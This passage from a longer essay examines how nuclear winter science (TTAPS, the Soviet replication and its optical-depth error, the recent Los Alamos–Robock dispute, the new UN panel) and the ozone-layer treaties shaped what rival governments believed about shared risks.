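*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks the claim into a chain of physical steps. Nuclear explosions over cities start many fires at once. In still air over flat ground, these may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose central column of rising hot air pulls in wind from every side. The inward wind keeps the fire from spreading, but almost everything burnable inside the firestorm burns, and the column can carry smoke very high.

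The most important part of the smoke is soot, which absorbs light strongly. Rain washes some of it out as it rises, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain, can stay there much longer. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the hemisphere. The ground then cools because the soot blocks sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space (Martin 1988, *Nuclear winter*).

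Nobody can test the whole chain without a war, so researchers estimate each step separately. They have to assume which targets the two sides hit, how much fuel each city holds, how much of it burns, how much soot it gives off and how high the soot rises. An error in the fuel estimate carries through to the predicted temperature, however good the climate model is.

### The studies of 1982 and 1983

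In 1982 *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, published a special issue on nuclear war. Its editors had asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, to write about the atmosphere. According to Martin, Crutzen and John Birks of the University of Colorado first studied the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They found that the warheads of the 1980s, which were smaller than those of the 1950s, would not put enough nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere to destroy much ozone. They then considered smoke, which they estimated could block between 50 and 99 per cent of sunlight, a condition they called "twilight at noon". They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

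Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, took that step in *Science* in December 1983. They are known as TTAPS, after their initials. In their baseline simulation of a 5,000-megaton war (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT), the temperature over land fell to roughly −20°C after about a month and stayed below normal for some 300 days.

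Their one-dimensional model represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column and used sunlight averaged over the year. It predicted steep cooling over land and very little over the oceans. The team wrote that oceans would moderate the cold on land, but Martin observes that most readers looked at the tables and the abstract, which stressed the extreme land figures.

The scenario that attracted the most attention used only 100 megatons, a fiftieth of the baseline. At first it cooled the land about as much as the baseline war did, though for a much shorter time. Sagan, an astronomer already famous from television, treated 100 megatons as a rough threshold for nuclear winter and argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below whatever the threshold was.

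The 100-megaton figure gave the superpowers a much less clear line than the one in the Magdeburg experiments, where students who knew where the danger began mostly cooperated. TTAPS had assumed 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, exploding over cities, and the cooling depended on how much urban area burned. Martin thinks any militarily realistic attack with 100 megatons would burn few cities and probably cause little cooling. Later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold.

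Martin traces much of the argument to a disagreement about what each side needed to prove. TTAPS and their allies wanted to show that the worst case was possible, because governments ought to know about it. Their critics focused on the most likely outcome, and expected anyone who predicted a nuclear winter to show that it would probably happen. So both could accept the same uncertainties and reach opposite conclusions. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, who had done important early modelling, came to think "nuclear autumn" a better description of the likely effects, but did not accept that this refuted the basic idea.

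### Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's model

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Moscow published a simulation in English in September 1983, before TTAPS appeared in *Science*. It modeled the atmosphere in three dimensions, which TTAPS did not, and let ocean temperatures change. Soviet spokesmen soon announced that Soviet and American scientists had reached the same result independently.

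The fullest account of the work's independence is *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986). Leon Goure, an analyst at the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation, wrote it for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons. He relied entirely on open publications and reports of scientific meetings.

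Goure found that the Soviet model was derived from one Americans had built by 1971. It divided the atmosphere into two layers and the globe into about 360 blocks, each 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. Aleksandrov ran it on a computer he described as ten times faster than an IBM personal computer but with less memory. The inputs were also Western. Aleksandrov had obtained an early version of the TTAPS study by April 1983. He and Stenchikov took the fires and smoke from Crutzen and Birks and from TTAPS, and chose the 10,000-megaton war, the most severe case available.

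The Soviet team also made the smoke's absorption about three times too strong. A layer of smoke with optical depth τ lets a fraction e^−τ of a beam of light straight through. Smoke and dust absorb some of the remaining light and scatter the rest, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. TTAPS had given an optical depth for absorption and scattering combined, but the Soviet team entered it as absorption alone. They used a depth of 7, and the corrected value was 2.2.

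Sunlight falls exponentially as absorption depth increases, so a threefold error in the depth changes the light by much more than a factor of three. With the sun overhead, and ignoring scattered light, smoke with an absorption depth of 7 lets through about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight. At a depth of 2.2 it lets through 11 per cent, roughly 120 times as much. Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that the error was equivalent to putting about a billion tonnes of smoke into the air, instead of the 225 million that TTAPS had assumed.

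Western scientists pointed out the error repeatedly, and Stenchikov corrected it in 1985 with P. Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences. In the original model, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of 15°C at its worst and took about a year to recover. In the new runs, it cooled by 8 to 10°C and recovered in 50 to 70 days. Part of the difference arose because Stenchikov and Carl also started with less smoke in the upper air and let rain remove more of it. Some regions, including central North America and Siberia, still cooled by 20 to 40°C within 40 days, which Stenchikov thought was enough to cause dire ecological consequences.

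Senior Soviet spokesmen ignored the correction, which Stenchikov published in *The Night After*. The book's editor, Yevgeny Velikhov, was a physicist and vice-president of the Academy who had access to Mikhail Gorbachev. His introduction still described temperatures 20 to 50°C below normal. In November 1985 Nikita Moiseyev, Stenchikov's superior at the Computing Center, repeated the old figures to reporters and said that the two countries' scientists had worked "independently of one another, using different models and methodologies".

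### The Washington–Moscow exchange

American and Soviet scientists discussed the findings by satellite television during a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983. Sagan asked the Soviet side for three things that Western scientists did not have: the sizes of the dust particles from Soviet atmospheric tests before 1963, the sizes and light absorption of smoke particles from large Soviet fires, and Soviet views on which war scenarios were likely.

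According to Goure, the Soviet scientists never supplied these data, at that meeting or at two conferences in the Soviet Union the following spring. The data could have made the Soviet work a real check on the American work. Soviet scientists could hardly have disclosed military secrets on television, and Goure accepts that they could not discuss their own country's war scenarios in public. Secrecy is a less plausible reason for withholding data on forest smoke. In August 1984, when a group from Livermore visited Moscow, the organisers cancelled two papers on large fires, and Moiseyev said that the Computing Center had postponed that research because it was too difficult.

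The Siberian forest and peat fires of 1915 were a promising source of public Soviet evidence about nuclear winter that nobody could have copied from an American paper. That summer, smoke spread over an area that observers put at 6.8 million square kilometres. Sunlight in Siberia fell by 35 per cent in August and harvests suffered, but average temperatures do not seem to have changed much. Two Soviet physicists did not re-examine the fires until May 1986. They concluded that the burned area had been a tenth of the reported size and that forest smoke differed from the smoke of a burning city, so the fires settle little about nuclear winter.

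Goure concluded that Soviet scientists had contributed little and that the government had used the subject mainly for propaganda. The Pentagon took the same view in a report Congress had ordered in 1985. Scouras and colleagues quote the Pentagon's complaint that Soviet behaviour so far had been "to mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and to exploit it for propaganda.

Both judgements came from an adversary with reasons to doubt. If the Pentagon had accepted the worst forecasts, it would have had to explain why it still planned for nuclear war, and it would have given Moscow a success with Western peace movements. Even so, Goure's technical claims are easy to check, because the numbers were published and Aleksandrov acknowledged where the model came from. Goure's claims about motive are weaker. He suggests that the Computing Center may have published the 1985 correction mainly to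 protect its reputation abroad. By that reasoning, both the Soviet mistake and its correction were propaganda, so Soviet scientists had no way to show good faith.

Some of Goure's own evidence suggests that Soviet scientists were more candid in private. In unpublicised meetings they generally did not dispute the milder American results. At the Moscow meeting of August 1984, Mikhail Budyko, a leading Soviet climatologist, said there had been too much duplication and called for methods independent of the existing models. He proposed studying the difference between seasons, the climate of the past hundred years and prehistoric mass extinctions.

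The Soviet press judged American science by its sponsors. In July 1986 *Pravda* and the army newspaper *Red Star* suggested that American scientists had produced the new, milder forecasts to please the Pentagon. *Red Star* named Thompson, Schneider and MacCracken.

### When a second study counts

The example of Norland and Sarn shows why independence matters. Suppose a minister in Norland thinks the rock wall is as likely to be weak as sound. Norland's geologists have crude instruments. They call a weak wall weak 80 per cent of the time, but they also call a sound wall weak 40 per cent of the time. If they report that the wall is weak, the odds that it is weak rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent.

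Now Sarn's geologists report a weak wall as well. If they made their own survey with equally crude instruments whose errors had nothing to do with Norland's, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If they took Norland's measurements and repeated the sums, they were bound to reach the same answer, right or wrong, and the minister should stay at 67 per cent. The general rule is

new odds = old odds × P(second report, if the danger is real) / P(second report, if it is not),

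where both probabilities take the first report as given. When the two are equal, the second report adds nothing.

A second team's confirmation adds no evidence if the team is equally likely to report the danger whether or not it is real. This can happen because the team uses the first team's data, because it uses the same model with the same faults, or because its sponsor would have announced the danger in any case. An independent confirmation therefore needs separate data, models and interests. A finding persuades an adversary most when it is inconvenient for the people who paid for it. Suppose Sarn badly wants to go on tunnelling, so that its geologists would report a weak wall 60 per cent of the time if it were weak but only 10 per cent of the time if it were sound. Their report would raise a rival minister's odds that the wall is weak from 2:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent.

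Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's work fails the test on data, since all the important inputs came from TTAPS and from Crutzen and Birks. It does a little better on models. Their three-dimensional atmosphere with a changing ocean could have shown that the cold was an artefact of TTAPS's single-column model. It did not, but the optical-depth error spoiled the comparison. Georgy Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, at the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, had a more original model that drew on their studies of dust storms on Mars, but they also used Western figures for the smoke.

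Kirill Kondratyev of the Institute of Lake Studies came closest to using separate data. He and his colleagues analysed measurements from high-altitude probes and crewed spacecraft during the atmospheric nuclear tests of 1958 to 1962. They estimated that the tests had cooled the Northern Hemisphere by 0.3°C and extrapolated to a fall of nearly 10°C after a war of 10,000 megatons. But they attributed the cooling to nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, so even a perfect result would not have been evidence about soot. Most of the assumptions behind the extrapolation also came from Western studies.

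Soviet interests in the alarming forecast were mixed. It helped the Soviet campaign against American missiles, and Goure shows that Moscow aimed most of its material on nuclear winter at foreigners. But the forecast was awkward at home, where a Soviet civil-defence journal warned in July 1984 that too much talk about the consequences of war could "morally disarm our people before the aggressor", nearly the phrase that Lieutenant-Colonel Rybkin had used in 1965. *Izvestiya* and other Soviet newspapers still published articles on nuclear winter, which is modest evidence that some officials took it seriously enough to accept that risk.

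A copied calculation can still help create a shared perception of risk. The minister in Norland learns nothing new about the wall from it, but the minister in Sarn may learn a good deal, because he trusts his own geologists more than Norland's. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran their calculation on a Soviet computer and defended the result in front of Soviet colleagues. That made the danger easier for Soviet officials to believe, regardless of how well it confirmed the original result. American officials could not tell whether Soviet officials had been persuaded, because they saw mostly what Moscow said to foreigners.

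### Whether leaders listened

In an interview that *The New York Times* published on 12 February 1985, Ronald Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might end with no victory for anyone, because it would wipe out the earth as people knew it. He recalled that volcanoes in the 1800s had brought snow in July to temperate countries, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. As president speaking on the record, he had little to gain by endorsing the theory of nuclear winter, which his opponents liked. But he had been saying in public since April 1982, before anyone had calculated a nuclear winter, that a nuclear war could not be won. The research probably gave him another argument for something he already believed.

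Gorbachev made his best-known statement on nuclear winter in 2000, when he told the American journalist Mark Hertsgaard that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would bring a winter extremely destructive to all life on earth, and that knowing this had been a great stimulus to act. This is direct testimony about his motives, but he gave it nine years after losing power, about the achievement he was proudest of. He had other reasons to fear nuclear war, including the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, which Goure expected to influence Soviet leaders more than any climate model.

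Nuclear winter had much less visible effect on Soviet military planning. Goure found no sign by mid-1986 that it had altered Soviet strategy, targeting or civil defence, and Soviet military writers ignored it, though he knew that secret studies might exist. His one hint of military interest was second-hand. At a meeting in Boston in January 1985, a Soviet scientist said that officers at one institute wanted someone to model smaller wars to see whether the effects would stay regional. Planners would ask this if they took the danger seriously and wanted to know how to fight a nuclear war without causing nuclear winter.

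The US Congress held hearings on nuclear winter, but the Pentagon concluded that the prospect strengthened the case for existing deterrence policy. In a 1985 report, it rejected the hope that fear of the climatic effects would by itself restrain Soviet leaders. It argued that the United States would probably never be certain what the Soviets understood about those effects, or how that understanding would shape their behaviour in a crisis. American officials therefore thought they lacked mutual knowledge and did not expect to gain it. Neither side tried to bring its arsenal under Sagan's threshold.

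The theory of nuclear winter influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and convinced people on both sides of the Iron Curtain, including Mikhail Gorbachev, who became general secretary. Historians have mostly understated this influence by treating the theory as a political campaign presented as science. The evidence suggests that it had a modest effect on what Reagan and Gorbachev said, and perhaps on how hard they pushed for disarmament, but no visible effect on how their armed forces planned to fight.

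### The dispute since 2007

Research almost stopped when the Cold War ended. Scouras and colleagues consider that the main cause, but also blame the mixing of science with politics and the lack of practical policies to follow from the findings. Research revived in 2007, when a group of American scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the average temperature over land would fall by 1 to 2°C for several years and rainfall would drop by 10 per cent. In a new simulation published in 2008, a war between the United States and Russia lowered temperatures by 7 to 8°C for years, and they were still 4°C lower after a decade.

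In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, repeated the India–Pakistan case using the same exchange and climate model as an earlier study by Michael Mills and colleagues, who had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The Los Alamos team found small climate effects that were unlikely to last, and no nuclear winter in any of their runs. The two teams disagreed about the fires. The Los Alamos researchers simulated one in detail and found that little of its soot rose high enough to have much effect on the climate. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who had worked with Mills, replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city, where they expected more fuel and a firestorm.

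A Livermore team then ran its own simulations and got results between the two. The simulated smoke rose higher and cooled the earth more than in the Los Alamos study, but the cooling ended sooner than Mills and colleagues had predicted.

In 1983 two different climate models agreed because they used the same smoke estimates, whereas in 2018 the same model gave opposite answers because the smoke estimates differed. To persuade a sceptical government, a confirming study therefore needs independent estimates of fuel and fire more than it needs an independent climate model. The 2018 dispute is also weak evidence against the assumption that weapons laboratories always find what suits them, since two of them disagreed. In 2025 a US National Academies study requested by Congress reported that large uncertainties remained throughout the chain of events, from the choice of targets to the effects on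 society.

Most of these calculations are American, and Scouras and colleagues know of no nuclear winter study of a war between the United States and China. They recommend that researchers agree on scenarios with the Pentagon so that the US government accepts the results. That would help in Washington, but it would give Beijing and Moscow a new reason to distrust the results.

### The UN panel

The United Nations has begun trying to produce evidence that no single government owns. The last study the General Assembly had ordered on the subject dated from 1988. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new independent panel, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 1 November by 144 votes to 3. The full Assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).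 The nuclear-armed states voted as follows.

| State | Committee, 1 November 2024 | Assembly, 24 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | No |
| Russia | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | Abstained | No vote recorded |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |

China was the only nuclear power to vote for the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war (Diaz-Maurin 2024, *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*). France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade their NATO allies to vote against it, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (*New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*).

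A government can vote against the study and still accept the danger. *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*, a news report reposted by BritCham Singapore, quotes a British Foreign Office spokesperson as saying that nuclear war would be devastating and that "we don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that". If the British government means this, it accepts the scale of the harm and objects only to the panel. But when a nuclear power says it already knows the danger, its rivals have to guess whether it believes the Los Alamos estimate or Robock's. It is hard to see how governments could reach common knowledge of a danger while each keeps its own estimate of how large it is. China's vote in favour is welcome but weak evidence, since supporting a study commits it to nothing.

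The panel's 21 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general chose them from government nominations and a public call, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. They first met on 4 and 5 September 2025 and elected Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as chair. That October, Cetto told the disarmament committee that one working group would study the physical effects, including fire and climate, a second the direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and a third the knock-on damage to economies and government (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). The panel can review existing research and commission more.

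The panel consulted governments and other groups in New York on 30 April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN calendar also listed a panel meeting in Geneva for mid-September. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, a long-running network of scientists that works on nuclear risks, described the panel's work in November as still under way. The General Assembly is due to consider the final report in 2027.

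At a UN event in May 2026, the head of the disarmament office said it was not enough to repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won: "We must explain why it cannot be won" (UNODA, 2026). The panel is better placed to do that than Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were, because its members do not work for one side. But it may not have its own data. If it mostly reviews published work, it will inherit the disagreement about fuel and firestorms unless it commissions new estimates of how cities burn. The governments that know those cities best may not help with the estimates.

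Some members have also made statements that sceptics could use against the panel. Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor and atomic bomb survivor whom the panel chose as a deputy chair, told reporters at the first meeting that he hoped to show "through the power of science, that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Nobody has established that it would, and a government that wanted to dismiss an alarming report could quote him. The panel's mandate offers some protection because it requires members to set out where scientists agree and where they need more research. Moscow, Paris or London would find it harder to dismiss a report that assessed the Los Alamos result fairly.

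## Expert communities and joint assessments: the ozone layer

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists thought CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and that the extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground would cause more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops. Yet when the governments signed, nobody had shown a worldwide loss of ozone, and scientists had not settled what was causing a large seasonal loss over Antarctica. One influential explanation for the agreement is that a network of experts persuaded governments to act before there was proof.

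The main dispute over the treaty was between the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. They were military allies competing for chemical markets, which makes this an easier case than nuclear winter. But the treaty also depended on the participation of the Soviet Union, which was a full rival of the United States, and China, which later became one.

### Haas's epistemic communities

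Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied such networks and called them epistemic communities. The standard definition comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy makers need there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

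- Principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act. In the ozone case this was roughly the belief that people should not leave a serious and lasting harm to later generations in order to avoid modest costs.
- Causal beliefs about what leads to what, from which they can work out what a policy would do. Here, CFCs release chlorine, and chlorine destroys ozone.
- Notions of validity, or agreed ways of weighing and testing evidence in their field.
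- A common policy enterprise, in this case controls on CFCs.

Atmospheric chemists generally share standards of evidence but may want different policies. Lobbyists for a chemical company want the same policy and have no shared test that could make them give it up.

Haas's account of how these networks gain influence begins with uncertainty. Governments often cannot tell where their interests lie, because they do not understand the physical process involved or because the outcome depends on what other governments choose. They then need somebody to interpret the measurements and explain what is likely to follow from each choice, which raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions cannot do. Officials sometimes do not notice how little they know until there is a crisis, and experts sometimes cause the crisis by publishing an alarming result.

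Officials who ask experts for advice tend to give them responsibilities too. Members of the expert network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they draft the options from which ministers choose. Because the network crosses borders, officials in several countries hear much the same account of the problem. A government that accepts this account may put pressure on others, and the institutions governments set up can outlast the balance of power that first supported them.

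An expert community that spans rival states may help them most by letting each side know what the other is hearing from its experts. If the chief geologists of Norland and Sarn had trained together and written to each other for years, each minister would have a fair idea of the advice the other was getting. This would let the two states move from parallel belief to mutual knowledge without relying on spies, though it would fall short of common knowledge.

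Haas acknowledged that experts' influence has limits. He reported that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived, and that politics tends to decide when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are split. He also accepted that how far states follow experts depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, a Spanish version of the special issue's conclusion, suggest that cooperation may depend on how far states put their power behind practices that experts helped to create.

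### From hypothesis to treaty

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them excellent refrigerants. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was also the danger. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl). Chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

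- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The net effect is that one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom become two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, so a single atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The most common CFCs last 50 to 100 years, so the damage would continue for decades after everyone stopped using them.

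The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a 1971 estimate held that a 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, and American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, relying on a hypothesis and model calculations without any measured loss of ozone. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, fought the hypothesis but made a promise that it was later held to. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, quoted in the sociologist Reiner Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes*, DuPont said it would stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard.

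European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the cost of restricting CFCs. They mostly settled for voluntary codes and symbolic measures, and Europe overtook the United States as a source of CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. No model had predicted this. According to Grundmann, people had previously expected a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a century. NASA, the American space agency, found the same loss in its satellite data and showed that it covered an area the size of the United States. The finding had far stronger independent confirmation than the Soviet work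 on nuclear winter. A ground instrument and a satellite had measured the loss separately, and the first report came from a publicly funded institute in Britain, whose government opposed controls.

Before the international assessment completed at the end of 1985 and published in 1986, governments had relied largely on separate reviews whose conclusions differed, so each could cite the one that suited it. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission, the West German research ministry and others sponsored the new assessment together, and about 150 scientists from several countries contributed. It concluded that CFC emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce global ozone by about 9 per cent, and that continued growth in emissions would cause much larger losses. It made no policy recommendations, and Washington and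 Brussels drew different conclusions from it. But neither could dismiss it as the other side's science, since both had helped to pay for it. Governments later used the same format for climate change and, more recently, for AI.

In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers from several countries to Würzburg, in West Germany, to run the same proposed controls through their different models. The results were close enough for UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, to tell the negotiators that they could no longer oppose regulation by pointing to disagreement among scientists.

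Scientists still did not know a lot about ozone loss. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that the models had given varying and sometimes contradictory answers with each refinement (Benedick 2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries lived, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, and it was officially not on the agenda at Montreal.

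The decisive evidence about the ozone hole came too late to inform the treaty signed in Montreal. In August and September 1987, American aircraft flew from Chile into the polar stratosphere and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Bass Connections, a Duke University research programme, marks this in its timeline as the "smoking gun". The scientists announced their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. Governments had therefore agreed to the treaty as a precaution. Roger Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, is right to reject the popular story that scientists reached a consensus and governments then acted on it.

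They then tightened the treaty quickly. These were the required cuts for industrial countries, measured against 1986 levels:

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, end by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 |

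The evidence was mainly what changed between Montreal and London. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter in Edward Parson's history of the ozone treaties, covers the major changes in scientific understanding after the signing. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, organised by NASA, reported that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986, and by up to 6.2 per cent in winter. These losses, at the latitudes of Europe and most of the United States, were larger than the models had predicted.

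DuPont changed its position within days of the panel's report. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in emissions. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The panel influenced that decision and the phase-out agreed in London. It reported six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, too late to have influenced the signing, though Sunstein lists it among the findings that paved the way to Montreal.

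### How the Americans and Europeans compromised

Even when the Americans and the Europeans agreed on the need for limits, they disagreed about what to limit. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated the main control article, described the quarrel in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The Europeans, who exported about 40 per cent of what they made, wanted to limit only production.

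Suppose Europe made 100 tonnes, used 60 and exported 40. Under a production limit of 50 tonnes, it could keep all 50 for its own users and stop exporting. European users would then lose a sixth of their supply, and customers abroad would get nothing from Europe. If the limit instead halved consumption, European users would have to manage with 30 tonnes, but European factories could go on exporting.

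Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission concluded that the only way to reach a deal was to limit both. Their instructions prevented either of them from proposing this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it. Both then called the proposal interesting and took it home. Reinstein still had to push it through in Washington over the EPA's objections. The compromise depended on knowing what each side could accept and required no further agreement about chemistry.

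### The Soviet Union, China and India

According to Reinstein, the Soviet delegation was fairly quiet and worried mainly about keeping halons for military planes. Halons are bromine compounds that destroy ozone even more effectively than CFCs, but they are also very good at putting out fires in aircraft cockpits. The Americans also wanted to keep them for military planes, and the treaty only froze halons.

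The Soviet Union was also planning new CFC factories under its five-year plan for 1986 to 1990, and a cut measured from 1986 output would have left no room for them. The negotiators solved this with Article 2, paragraph 6 of the treaty, which let a country add the output of new plants to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987 and provided for them in national legislation before 1987. The country also had to finish the plants by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption to half a kilogram per person a year. The clause names no country, but its dates fit the Soviet plan.

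Moscow could therefore join without giving up its planned factories. The Soviet signature shows that the leaders thought the treaty was worth joining on those terms, but it is weak evidence that they feared ozone loss as much as American officials did, or that either side knew how much the other feared it.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten more years before they had to start cutting, provided their use per person stayed low. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Reinstein said this was a message to fast-growing exporters such as South Korea that they would not profit from staying out.

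China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after richer countries agreed to pay. In London in 1990, they set up a fund to help developing countries switch, with $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Sunstein, cuts did not look worthwhile to developing countries on domestic costs and benefits alone. He suggests that one reason may be that skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin. For such countries the risk was mutual only in part, so it took money and market access to bring them in.

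### Did experts persuade governments, or did the treaty simply pay?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas applies his theory to the ozone treaty, using more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He credits a transnational epistemic community with shaping both the timing and the strictness of the rules. He argues that the community's most important achievement was to influence the United States and DuPont, which then changed the situation for every other government and company.

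Sunstein explains the treaty with little help from the experts. His argument has three main premises:

1. Governments decide on international environmental agreements mainly by what they expect to gain and lose at home.
2. The US government believed that its gains would be far greater than its costs, even if no other country acted.
3. American pressure was the main reason for the treaty's success.

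For the second premise he relies on EPA estimates from the time. The money figures below are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from avoided illness. The EPA projected over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls. If the US government believed these figures, it was like a Norland that does better by stopping even if Sarn keeps blasting. Sunstein accordingly denies that the ozone problem was a prisoner's dilemma. This would also explain how the treaty survived so much uncertainty about the danger. Unlike the Magdeburg students, who gained by holding back chips, the United States would not have gained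 by continuing to use CFCs.

The figures also show why the United States wanted other countries to cut emissions too. Acting alone would have reduced ozone loss in 2100 only from 50 to 49 per cent, because other countries' emissions were growing. The treaty was worth about $2,200 billion more to Americans than unilateral cuts, so they had a large stake in what other governments believed about the risk.

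All three premises can be challenged. Daniel Magraw disputes the first in his reply, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*. According to the editors' summary published with the exchange, he doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks governments may have other motives.

The second premise is accurate but tends to support Haas, because scientists supplied the estimates of the benefits. When models predicted smaller ozone losses in the early 1980s, American enthusiasm for regulation fell too, though the Reagan administration's dislike of regulation also played a part. In 1982 members of the US delegation said that they would not have banned aerosol propellants in 1977 if they had known what they knew by then. The State Department also set out its principles for a treaty in November 1986, before the 1987 study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers that settled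 the argument inside the administration. Cost-benefit analysis may explain why the American position survived its critics in Washington, but it does not explain where the position came from.

Europe's position is the biggest problem for the third premise. Britons and Germans are also at risk of skin cancer, so a treaty that benefited Americans so much should have looked at least worthwhile to them. Yet the European Community asked only for a freeze. Sunstein suggests that it may have misjudged its own costs and benefits. If so, the Community and the United States differed in their beliefs, which is the kind of difference Haas's theory is about.

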